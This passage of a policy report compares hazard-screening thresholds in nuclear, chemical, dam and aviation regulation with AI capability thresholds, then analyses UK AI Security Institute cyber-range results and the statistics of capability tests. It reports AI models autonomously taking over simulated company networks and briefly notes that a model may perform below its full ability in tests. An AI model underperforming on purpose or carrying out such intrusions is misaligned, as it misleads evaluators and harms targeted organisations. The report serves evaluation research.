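A facility with 100 curies of plutonium-239 would be in category 2 under the standard and category 3 under the directive, provided that an accidental chain reaction was impossible. The categories differ because of how the lungs are assumed to absorb the material. The standard is based on the chemical form that would give the largest dose, whereas the directive uses a default form meant for cases where nobody knows what is present. The Board objected that the department knows what its facilities hold and that the default is too lenient for some of them. It advised the department to stop using the directive.

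The category 3 thresholds changed because the 1992 standard described its method incompletely. The department had taken a set of values from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and multiplied them by 20. The EPA had limited both the whole-body dose and the dose to any single organ, but the standard described only the whole-body limit. When officials later recalculated the thresholds, they followed the text and left out the organ limit. Many thresholds rose as a result, including some for substances such as plutonium, which does more harm to bone than the whole-body dose indicates.

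A facility manager who looked up the new number would have seen no sign of a mistake. The Board could find the omission because the original derivation was still available. If an AI capability threshold were published without its derivation, the same mistake could go unnoticed, and testers could apply the threshold consistently for years after everyone had forgotten what it was meant to represent.

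### Chemicals measured in tonnes

*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets out the European Union's current rules on major chemical accidents. It is known as Seveso III, after an Italian town contaminated by a release of dioxin in 1976. The directive lists two quantities for each dangerous substance or group of substances. A site that holds at least the first quantity is in the lower tier, and one that holds at least the second is in the upper tier. The quantities are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes for one grade of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can explode.

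An operator could stay out of scope by holding many chemicals in amounts just below their thresholds, so the directive has an addition rule like the one for radioactive materials. A site that holds 60% of one threshold and 50% of another has a total of 110%, which brings it into scope. Here is the calculation for a site with chlorine and bromine:

| | Amount held | Share of lower-tier quantity | Share of upper-tier quantity |
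|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 tonnes | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/25 = 0.24 |
| Bromine | 10 tonnes | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.10 | 0.34 |

The site is in the lower tier, although neither chemical would put it there alone. Operators make the calculation separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as explosion, and environmental hazards, so a purely toxic substance and a purely explosive one don't count towards the same total.

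A site that reaches a tier can still operate, but its operator takes on duties. The European Parliament and Council require upper-tier operators to write a safety report showing that they have identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. Lower-tier sites have lighter duties. Tonnage alone determines the tier, so a well-run site with new tanks is in the same tier as a badly run one with the same stock. A site that exceeds a threshold for only a few weeks may still be in scope. In 2015 Europe changed how it classifies toxic chemicals, so some sites could change tier without changing what they stored.

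The addition rule suggests a partial remedy for AI capability screens that miss dangerous combinations of abilities. A developer could count partial results towards a common total, but would need further evidence to decide how to add them, because scores on different tests have no common unit of harm. A model with 60% of one dangerous ability and 50% of another might be harmless, or it might be more dangerous than a model with either ability in full.

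### People in the path of an accident

The EPA's rules on chemical accidents also start with a quantity. The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds (a little over one tonne) in a single industrial process, while the European threshold is ten tonnes for a whole site. The physical properties of chlorine therefore don't determine on their own where the threshold should be.

Once a process is in scope, the operator calculates how far a worst-case release would travel before it became too weak to cause serious harm. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest vessel empties in ten minutes, in light wind and stable air that disperse the gas slowly. The process qualifies for the lightest of three programmes if that distance falls short of the nearest home, school or other public place, the process has caused no serious harm off the site in the past five years, and the operator has coordinated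 its emergency plans with local responders. Processes that fail any of these conditions need a fuller programme to prevent accidents.

A process whose worst-case cloud would travel three kilometres meets the distance condition if the nearest house is five kilometres away. It would fail if a developer later built homes two kilometres away, even though nothing at the plant had changed. The only evidence about frequency is the five-year accident record, and five years without an accident provide almost no information about an accident expected once in 1,000 years.

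American dam regulators commonly sort dams in a similar way. A dam has "high hazard potential" if its failure would probably kill at least one person. It has "significant" potential if deaths are unlikely but the economic or environmental damage could be serious, and "low" potential if the losses would be small. The class depends on what lies downstream, not on the dam's condition, so a new, well-built dam above a town can be classed higher than a crumbling one above empty fields. New houses downstream can move a dam into a higher class.

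Regulators use a dam's hazard class to set requirements such as how large a flood it must withstand, how often engineers inspect it and whether the owner needs an emergency plan. Like an AI capability class, the hazard class is little help in deciding where to spend money first, because high-hazard dams may threaten anything from a single farmhouse to a city, and some may be far more likely to fail than others.

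### What the classes decide

The schemes differ most in whether they use probabilities and in what the stricter class entails.

| Scheme | What people measure | Where the threshold came from | Probabilities? | What the stricter class brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear components | Effect of a part on the plant's risk | Earlier uses, then a check on total risk | Yes | Special treatment, or a duty to perform as the PRA assumes |
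| Department of Energy facilities | Radioactive material held | Dose at a fixed distance | No | Fuller accident analysis and safety controls |
| Seveso III | Tonnes held | A list in the directive | No | A safety report |
| EPA programmes | Quantity, then distance of the worst case | A listed quantity, then the nearest public place | No, apart from recent accidents | A fuller prevention programme |
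| Dams | Probable deaths and damage downstream | Whether anyone would probably die | No | Stricter design, inspection and planning |

None of the four schemes without probabilities uses the class to decide whether an activity is acceptable. An upper-tier chlorine plant may keep operating, and the owner of a high-hazard dam doesn't have to drain the reservoir. After a false alarm, the operator usually has to do a study and take some precautions, so regulators can accept a crude measure that produces many false alarms. If the same tonnage determined whether a plant had to close, operators would have a much stronger case for demanding an estimate of the plant's actual risk.

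Putting a site in the lenient class doesn't mean its risk is acceptable either, though people may come to read "out of scope" as "safe". Nine tonnes of chlorine can kill people just as ten can. A site that holds nine is exempt from the extra duties but must still obey ordinary laws on workplace safety and pollution.

The nuclear rule works in the opposite direction. A component starts with strict treatment because of its old label. To relax that treatment, the operator must produce a risk model, pass the other tests and keep monitoring the component afterwards. Even a component that meets all these requirements must stay in the plant and keep working.

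AI policy has borrowed from both patterns without always distinguishing them. The EU's compute threshold resembles a Seveso tier, since it identifies models whose developers must do more assessment. So does the first of the Frontier Model Forum's two thresholds when it only triggers a closer look. But Google DeepMind deems the risk from a model acceptable if the model stays below its first threshold. That is a stronger conclusion than European regulators draw about a site with nine tonnes of chlorine, and it relies on testing a model's abilities, which is much harder than measuring a quantity of chlorine.

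## When engineers accept a screen in place of a probability calculation

Under 10 CFR 50.69, an American nuclear plant needs a risk model before it may relax the treatment of even one valve. In 2021, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to consider whether the developer of a very safe new reactor could do without a risk model. After five years of public argument, the Commission refused in March 2026 to let developers using its new licensing rules rely on a single worst-case calculation.

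Engineers in other fields skip the probability calculation for two reasons. Sometimes they can show that even the worst outcome would be tolerable. In other cases, as with most software, they cannot establish the probability, so they match the care they take to the harm a failure could do. AI developers mostly favour screens because they cannot estimate the probability, so their situation is closer to that of software engineers.

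### A dose limit instead of a risk model

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write licensing rules for reactors unlike today's large water-cooled ones. The new rules, known as Part 53, began as a framework built around probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The staff then added a more traditional framework. They explained at a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2022) that some in the industry had complained the PRA-led rules did not match international practice.

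The traditional framework included a way around the PRA, called the Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights, or AERI. The slides in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53 “Licensing and Regulation of Advanced Nuclear Reactors”* (2022) trace it to an attempt to match the detail of a PRA to the reactor. A developer could use AERI only if the worst accident would expose a person standing 100 metres from the plant to very little radiation. The NRC's *Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) Framework*, an early draft guide, gave these limits:

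| Time after the release | Most the person may receive |
|---|---|
| First four days | 1 rem |
| Rest of the first year | 2 rem more |
| Each later year | 0.5 rem |

The limits add up to 27.5 rem over 50 years. They match the doses at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises officials to consider evacuating people or moving them away for longer. People living near a reactor that qualified could therefore stay at home after its worst accident.

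To test a design, the developer lists possible accidents and calculates the dose from a "bounding event" at least as bad as any of them. The developer can combine the worst features of several accidents into one event, or analyse more than one event if none is clearly the worst. In one possible bounding event, the reactor fails to shut down and can lose heat only by conduction and radiation. The NRC accepted that some developers might have to lower a reactor's power to pass.

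The drafts differed over which protections the developer could count. The early draft allowed only inherent features, such as the properties of a material or a fixed shape. A later draft, the NRC's *Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) Methodology*, kept the dose limits but also allowed passive equipment that would work without being switched on, survive the accident, and be safe from any credible human mistake. Neither draft let the developer count pumps or other active systems, or reduce the calculated dose because the accident was unlikely.

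The staff also revised the entry conditions between two meetings in October and November 2022. In its *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023), the NRC attributed the change to outside comments and its own calculations. The committee, a group of experts who advise the Commission, welcomed the flexibility but warned in its *Final Letter on Draft 10 CFR Part 53 Rulemaking Language* (2022) that the new condition might let in reactors with too much power and radioactive material for AERI. It recommended trying the condition on a range of designs first.

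The committee also asked the NRC to document the "simple novel analysis" behind the entry conditions. Without that documentation, outsiders could check whether a reactor met the limits but could not find an error in the limits themselves, like the one in the Department of Energy's category 3 thresholds.

### What the developer still had to look for

A developer who met the dose limit could skip the PRA but still had to search for ways the plant could fail. The NRC wanted developers to look for "severe accident vulnerabilities", meaning too much reliance on any one design feature. The search had to cover every source of radioactivity on the site and every operating state, including shutdown.

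Under the guide, a developer had to consider single failures that could cause a severe accident, and operator errors, including failures to act. It had to trace cables whose loss in a fire would disable several systems, and pipes whose rupture would do the same. It also had to consider combinations of outside events, such as an earthquake that breaks a dam and floods the site.

The developer also had to look for "cliff edges", where a small change in conditions makes the plant much less safe. For example, floodwater ten centimetres below the top of a flood wall does no damage, but water ten centimetres above it may reach the electrical equipment. A calculation of average conditions can easily miss a cliff edge.

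If the search found a vulnerability, the NRC expected the developer to change the design or justify leaving it unchanged. The developer also had to show that the plant had several layers of protection, keep the evaluation up to date, and review it at least every five years. Each review had to consider whether the bounding event was still the right one.

AERI replaced the probabilities in a PRA but kept much of the search for accident scenarios, so it removed less work than its critics and supporters sometimes implied. That search is also the part of AI risk modelling that specialists find hardest to complete. A developer who chose AERI gave up the savings that 10 CFR 50.69 offers to plants with a PRA.

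### The accident that happens every year

After showing that the dose was low enough, the developer had to show that the plant met the NRC's safety goals. One goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying of cancer. The goals limit yearly risk, so the developer needed a frequency for the bounding event. One acceptable choice was to assume that the event happened once a year.

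The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, thought this made AERI useless. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Break With Reality*, it objected that no plant could have its worst accident, reopen within months and repeat the cycle for 40 years. It added up 40 accidents at about 25 rem each, for a total dose of 1,002 rem. In another article, *NRC Staff Whiffs On Nuclear Licensing Modernization*, the institute called the assumption a "poison pill" that would rule out any reactor except one with practically no release.

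A rough calculation shows how strict the assumption is. About one American in 500 dies of cancer each year, so the cancer goal, 0.1% of that risk, is two in a million per year. By a common estimate, each rem of radiation adds a 0.05% chance of fatal cancer. The table gives the average dose per accident that people within ten miles could receive without exceeding the goal.

| Assumed frequency of the worst accident | Average dose allowed per accident |
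|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.004 rem |
| Once in a 40-year licence | 0.16 rem |
| Once in 1,000 years | 4 rem |

The institute wanted the NRC to assume one accident per licence instead of one per year, which would have allowed 40 times the dose. But it misdescribed the rule. The NRC did not use any frequency to decide whether a reactor could enter AERI, and it was willing to consider a lower one for the later comparison if the developer could justify it. The yearly figure reflects the roughly one disturbance a year in water-cooled reactors that could start an accident. It treats every disturbance as if it led to the worst result, and was not a forecast of 40 accidents. If a plant meets the goal even under that assumption, nobody needs to know the true frequency.

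A reactor might also pass more easily than the institute suggested. Radioactive material spreads out as it travels and the wind carries it in only one direction, so the average dose within ten miles is far below the dose at 100 metres.

The objection still identifies a weakness. If a reactor failed the screen when an accident was assumed to happen once a year, but passed at once in 1,000 years, its developer would have to defend the lower frequency. That would require the kind of estimate the developer had chosen AERI to avoid. A screen without probabilities works best for items far from the threshold. For a borderline reactor, the developer must either accept a false alarm or estimate probabilities.

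### Why one bounding event was not enough

The Commission approved the PRA-led framework in March 2024, with exceptions, in the memorandum *Staff Requirements* (2024). The proposed rule it published that October left out the traditional framework, including AERI. But Congress had meanwhile passed the ADVANCE Act, which mentioned alternatives to PRA. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, asked the NRC to require a "risk evaluation" instead, so that developers could choose among several methods. Many others who commented on the rule agreed.

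The NRC (2026) partly relented in its responses to comments on the final rule. A developer may now use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination, alongside other accepted engineering methods. The alternative may supplement a full PRA or "possibly" replace it, which leaves developers with little certainty about whether they can forgo one. The NRC also acknowledges that the alternative methods are still under development.

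The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would not let a developer base a whole application on bounding analysis. Some companies had asked to analyse only a "maximum hypothetical accident", and pointed out that the NRC had given Kairos a construction permit for its Hermes reactor without a strict probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC replied that designing and licensing a plant from one event "does not comport to any systematic engineering approach". Developers can still use pessimistic calculations for particular quantities, such as the radiation dose outside the site fence.

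The distinction makes sense because a regulator has to decide whether the worst release is tolerable and also which parts need special treatment, how many operators the plant needs and what they must be able to do. Suppose the worst accident in a small reactor is a leak that no pump could stop. Analyzing that leak would give the right maximum dose but would not show that a pump prevents a dozen lesser accidents. Similarly, an AI developer that knew a model could not cause a catastrophe would still know little about which safeguards it needed against ordinary fraud.

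One commenter argued that new reactors have too little operating history for a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to produce useful results. The NRC answered that developers who did not understand what could go wrong, how often and with what results would have trouble getting a licence under any rules. This is also a good reply to the argument that AI should be screened because its failures are poorly understood. A screen can work without that understanding only if it limits the harm whatever the cause.

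Since 2009, the NRC had also required designers of new reactors to study the crash of a large airliner, but it dropped this fixed requirement from Part 53. The Commission decided that the separate study was no longer worth its cost because Part 53 already makes developers examine a wide range of failures and outside hazards. The NRC now relies more on this broad search than on a list of set accidents, though it has kept some of those. Developers who prefer the older, more prescriptive approach can still apply under Part 50.

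### Storms, floods and falling aircraft

Analysts use screens even when they build a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A site could face dozens of external hazards, from tornadoes to explosions on a nearby railway, and modelling all of them in full would take years. The 2009 American standard for nuclear PRAs, written by the engineering societies ASME and ANS, lets analysts screen some out.

Engineers assessing a nuclear plant can drop a hazard without any numbers if it cannot occur close enough to the plant to matter, or if it would do no more damage than events the plant can already withstand. They can also drop a slow hazard, such as coastal erosion, if operators would have ample time to respond. Otherwise, they may use a bounding calculation to show that the hazard would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. Or they can show that the worst version the plant is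 designed for occurs less than once in 100,000 years and would damage the core less than one time in ten.

For example, suppose an aircraft hits a nuclear plant once in 200,000 years, and analysts are confident that at most 5% of such crashes would damage the core. Crashes would then damage the core at most once in four million years, so analysts can leave them out of the full analysis. This calculation takes an afternoon instead of months, but it is still a probability calculation, because it needs estimates of how often aircraft hit the plant and how likely a crash is to damage the core.

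Engineers can safely skip the probability calculation only if the numbers in the screen are pessimistic. As the NRC points out, analysts have to show that a bounding analysis covers the likelihood of the outcome as well as its severity. Likelihood is hard to establish for rare natural events because records are short. A century of observations has only about a 10% chance of including a flood that comes once in 1,000 years.

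Small omissions can also add up. If analysts left out 20 hazards that each damaged the core 0.9 times in a million years, the total would be 18 times in a million years. If the plant's PRA gave a core-damage frequency of 20 in a million years, the actual frequency would be almost twice that. The true total for the omitted hazards should be much smaller because the estimates are pessimistic, but analysts can't confirm this without adding them up.

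### A fixed list for pipes and vessels

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, has gone further towards fixed criteria. Its method, which the NRC evaluated in 2025, sorts pipes, tanks and other parts meant to hold fluid under pressure, as part of the classification under 10 CFR 50.69. An earlier method required analysts to work out what would happen if each section of pipe broke. EPRI's method instead lists kinds of component that are always safety-significant, such as those that contain the reactor's main coolant.

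The list replaces much of the calculation for individual parts, but the plant still needs a risk model. It must already have a sound probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that covers floods from broken pipes, as well as programmes to control corrosion. A part that is not on the list still counts as safety-significant if the plant's PRA shows that its rupture would contribute too much to the risk of core damage.

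Engineers could write the list because earlier studies of many plants had repeatedly found that the same kinds of pipe mattered. Koessler and colleagues propose something similar for AI. But nuclear engineers had decades of models to draw on and could check the list against each plant's PRA, while AI developers have only a handful of models, mostly of cyberattacks.

### Software and the limits of testing

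Software engineers rarely have a risk model to use, because software does not wear out at a measurable rate as a pump does. Good software also fails too rarely for engineers to estimate a failure rate from the failures they observe.

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need a run so long that a program with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

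e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/λ

Testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to demonstrate that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Even 1,000 copies running day and night would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), as did Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

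Littlewood and Strigini also point out that if testers know nothing else about a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. The figures hold only if the tests resemble real use and nobody changes the program. After a significant change, the testers would have to start again.

Running several programs side by side does not solve the problem, because different programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, Knight and Leveson found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three separately written programs that each failed once in 1,000 hours would all fail together once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. To prove that joint failures were rare enough, testers would again need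 billions of hours.

Aviation regulators therefore classify software by how much harm its failure could cause. Under DO-178C, the industry's main standard, software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and must meet 71 objectives for design, review and testing. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26. Software that cannot affect safety has no objectives to meet. Meeting the Level A objectives does not prove any particular failure rate, and the standard warns against treating a level as a failure rate.

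Regulators use this screen, which involves no probability calculation, to decide how hard engineers must work, not to show that the risk is acceptable. They then rely on other protections, such as backup systems and pilots. The evidence that meeting 71 objectives makes software safe enough is indirect and comes mainly from the good record of aircraft built this way. AI capability thresholds could likewise determine how much protection a model needs, but they would not show that a protected model is safe.

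### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan depended on a threshold that was far too low. Its designers assumed in the 1960s that no tsunami would rise more than 3.1 metres above normal sea level at the site. They took the figure from a wave that had reached a nearby port in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. The main buildings stood at 10 metres, which seemed to leave a large margin.

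Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, raised its estimate of the highest tsunami there to 5.7 metres in 2002 and slightly above 6 metres in 2009. In 2008 its engineers also calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres by assuming, as a government panel had, that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's east coast. The company doubted this assumption and asked an engineering society to study it. It had built no new defences by March 2011, when a wave of about 14 metres hit the plant.

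The water flooded the buildings that held the electrical panels and most of the backup generators. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted. This was a cliff edge, because a 9-metre wave would have wrecked pumps on the shore but left the main buildings dry, while the 14-metre wave knocked out nearly all the power at once.

The designers reasonably chose to measure wave height, which largely determines how much a wave floods. But they wrongly treated the largest wave in a short record as the largest possible. They also had no good plan for a larger one. Generators on higher ground or in watertight rooms might have prevented the meltdowns even with the same poor estimate.

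A risk model might not have saved the plant. Analysts using the same short record could have given a 14-metre wave a tiny probability and screened it out. But drawing a risk curve would have required them to consider waves above 6 metres, and someone might have noticed how suddenly the damage grew above 10 metres. The company received that warning from the 2008 calculation, which included no probability, and still did not act in time.

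### The case for calculating anyway

George Apostolakis, an engineer who later served on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defended quantified risk assessment in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He thought the numbers should inform people who also consider safety margins and layers of protection, and did not claim they were accurate enough to settle a decision. The chief benefit is that analysts must work through thousands of combinations of failures and state how unsure they are, so others can see what matters most and challenge it.

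Nuclear regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which seemed to be the worst possible accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full probabilistic risk assessment, found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. Four years later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. A screen based on the largest pipe break would have directed attention away from this kind of accident.

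Apostolakis conceded that risk models handle some things badly, including software, mistakes during an accident, design errors and an organisation's attitude to safety. All of these are prominent in AI, so his defence supports AI risk models more for finding scenarios than for producing a number to compare with a limit. His defence also depends on independent reviewers who know enough to find mistakes, and AI has few of them.

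### Six conditions for relying on a screen

These cases suggest six conditions that might justify using a screen without a full probability calculation. For each condition, the table gives one case that meets it at least in part and one that does not.

| Condition | Meets it | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| The measured quantity bounds the harm | AERI's worst-case dose | Aviation software levels |
| The list of hazards is nearly complete | Search required under AERI | Tsunamis considered at Fukushima |
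| Errors lean towards screening in | EPRI's list, with a PRA as backstop | The 3.1-metre wave |
| Screened-out items are small in total | Combined check under 10 CFR 50.69 | External hazards judged one by one |
| Changes trigger a new screen | Five-yearly updates under Part 53 | The 2008 tsunami calculation |
| Baseline rules still cover what is screened out | Low-rated nuclear parts | Floods above the assumed height |

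A true bound on harm is the most valuable of the six, because it can make up for an incomplete list of hazards. If a building holds so little radioactive material that releasing all of it would hurt nobody, the cause of the release doesn't matter. AERI's bound was weaker because developers could count on inherent features to keep some material in. They still had to search for accidents that might defeat those features.

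The amount of chlorine in a tank limits how much can be released, but AI has no comparable limit, because someone who steals a model can run as many copies as their computers can support. Showing that a model lacks an ability needed for every route to a particular catastrophe would be a real bound only if the list of routes were complete and the test were reliable.

A screen can sensibly err towards false alarms when the stricter treatment is bearable. A reactor that failed to qualify for AERI would have needed a PRA, which is slow and expensive but doesn't stop the reactor from being built. But pessimistic assumptions can distort priorities. The NRC warned that they could make several accidents look equally bad when they were not, or hide a weakness that a realistic analysis would reveal.

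The condition on totals is easy to forget because most screens examine one item at a time. AERI took account of several reactors on one site, but a company that put single reactors on 1,000 sites could have passed the same test 1,000 times. The risk to people near each plant would stay within the safety goals, but the country would have 1,000 times as many chances of an accident as with one plant. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about "risk creep" is the same problem in AI.

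Requiring regular updates is also not enough if nobody has to act on the results. The NRC rejected requests to let operators update their risk evaluations only when a new standard appeared or a major event made an update necessary, and kept the five-year limit. Tokyo Electric recalculated more than once, but no rule required it to build defences while it studied the most alarming figure. For AI, five years between updates would be far too long, because a model that could not complete a simulated attack in 2025 might have a successor that could by spring 2026.

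Baseline rules matter most when the other conditions fail, because they limit the damage if a screen clears something hazardous. A nuclear part in the low class must still work, and an AERI reactor would still have had to meet the rest of the safety regulations. Fewer baseline rules cover an AI model below its developer's capability threshold. Laws against fraud and hacking still apply to anyone who misuses it, but the police usually get involved after the harm, and the developer may have no duty to watch for misuse before then.

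## How far capability tests can be trusted to catch hazardous systems

When an AI model completes a cyberattack in a test, the tester learns only the least that the model can do. A capability test therefore can't put an upper limit on a hazard the way a cap on a chemical inventory does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, described its latest cyberattack results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

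Capability tests are much better at showing that a model is hazardous than at showing that it is not. Success on a test is good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model with that ability can still fail if the testers make too few attempts, if they stop each attempt too early, or if the model performs below its full ability.

### The 32-step simulated attack

The simulated attack that Anterola and colleagues propose as a common trigger is AISI's "The Last Ones". The target is a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it, then gain full control. The network has weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as unpatched software and reused passwords.

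Each run stops after 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with the Anthropic models of late 2025 and early 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that nobody defends the network and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The table combines AISI's counts with average steps from Anterola and colleagues.

| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Completed runs at the full budget |
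|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, at a tenth of the budget | Not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a later version |

The average number of steps completed gave more warning than the number of completed runs. The best models' average rose from 11 to 16 to 22 steps in about five months, while no model completed a run until the end of that period. A developer that wants early warning of a dangerous ability should base its alert thresholds on partial progress. This is still a rough guide because some steps are harder than others. GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI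 could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry on with a long plan.

### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

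A jump from no completions to all completions between one model and the next leaves no time to prepare. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion count alone gave no sign that OpenAI's next flagship would succeed every time, and the test's designers didn't expect it to.

The Zero Energy results may also overstate the danger. A fault in the network's router gave the models more access than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Some standard Windows protections were off, and no security team was watching. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

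The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, thinks it possible, perhaps even probable, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. But it doesn't regard the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

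### Three counts for GPT-5.5

Sources disagree on how many times GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in AISI's tests. OpenAI's launch report for the model says AISI saw one completion in ten attempts. AISI first announced two in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), then updated the count to three in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anterola and colleagues use two, but the page of OpenAI's report that they cite gives one.

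AISI says Mythos Preview rose from three completions to six because the model tested was a newer version. It does not give this reason for the difference in GPT-5.5's counts. Those counts may come from fresh sets of runs or from different versions of the model, since OpenAI had supplied two, one of which refused fewer requests.

Chance alone could also explain the difference. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will complete exactly one run in ten 27% of the time, exactly two 30% of the time and exactly three 20% of the time. The 95% confidence ranges for the true success rate overlap almost entirely:

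| Completions in 10 runs | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |

The disagreement doesn't affect a screen with a threshold of one completion, because GPT-5.5 falls in the stricter class on all three counts. If the threshold were two completions in ten, the model would still fall in that class by AISI's figures, but not by OpenAI's.

### What ten failures prove

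If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, testers who run it ten times therefore have a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of seeing only failures and missing its ability.

The same formula gives the highest success rate consistent with a string of failures. A standard 95% range allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so for ten failures testers solve (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 31%. Testers who care only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% at that end, which lowers the limit to 26%.

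| Runs, all failures | Highest rate in the standard 95% range | Upper limit with all 5% at one end | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 31% | 26% | 35% |
| 15 | 22% | 18% | 21% |
| 59 | 6% | Just under 5% | 0.2% |

Even by the more lenient method, testers need 59 runs without a success to show that a model's success rate is below 5%. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as succeeding less than 5% of the time. AISI ran two of these models only five times at the full budget, so their true success rates could have been close to one in two. Their average of 11 steps makes such high rates unlikely, but the lack of completions in five runs does not rule them out.

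Running this kind of test 59 times costs about $5,000 at $85 a run, which is trivial for a company that trains advanced models, so a developer saves very little money by clearing a model after only ten runs. Testers can also carry out the runs at the same time.

Chance can also affect the results of OpenAI's own simulated attacks. The company runs each of 15 scenarios 16 times and records a pass if the model succeeds at least once. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario 56% of the time, so two identical models could easily get different results. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and the newer GPT-5.4 passed 11, but those totals aren't enough to tell whether the newer model was any worse.

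Leading models also performed inconsistently from one run to the next on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests built on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests. Of these, 166 reported the proportion of passes and failures as their main or only result, typically without a confidence range.

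### Whether to guard against a lucky run

The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose fires at the first success, so one lucky run can set it off. Requiring the lower end of the confidence range to exceed 1%, instead of zero, would protect against this. The lower end is only 0.25% after one success in ten runs, so a model would need two successes to set off the trigger. But a model with a true success rate of 10% gets two or more successes in ten runs only 26% of the time, so the stricter rule would raise the chance of falsely clearing it from 35% to 74%.

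A model can't guess its way through 32 steps that depend on one another, so a genuine completion shows that it has the ability, even if it rarely succeeds again. An attacker can also keep trying. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, 20 attempts cost about $1,700 and give an 88% chance of at least one success, provided nobody notices the failures.

A false alarm is more likely to come from a fault in the test than from luck. The router error in Zero Energy could have allowed a model to pass that would otherwise have failed. Testers can check for such faults by reading the record of the successful run, correcting whatever helped the model and running the test again. This addresses the cause of the false alarm without making the test more likely to miss a dangerous model.

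### Errors that more runs cannot fix

Repeating a test reduces errors that come from chance, but it doesn't help if the test conditions make a capable model fail. The clearest example is a low token limit. On AISI's six hacking tasks that take human experts eight hours or more, GPT-5.5 solved five every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the 32-step attack, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

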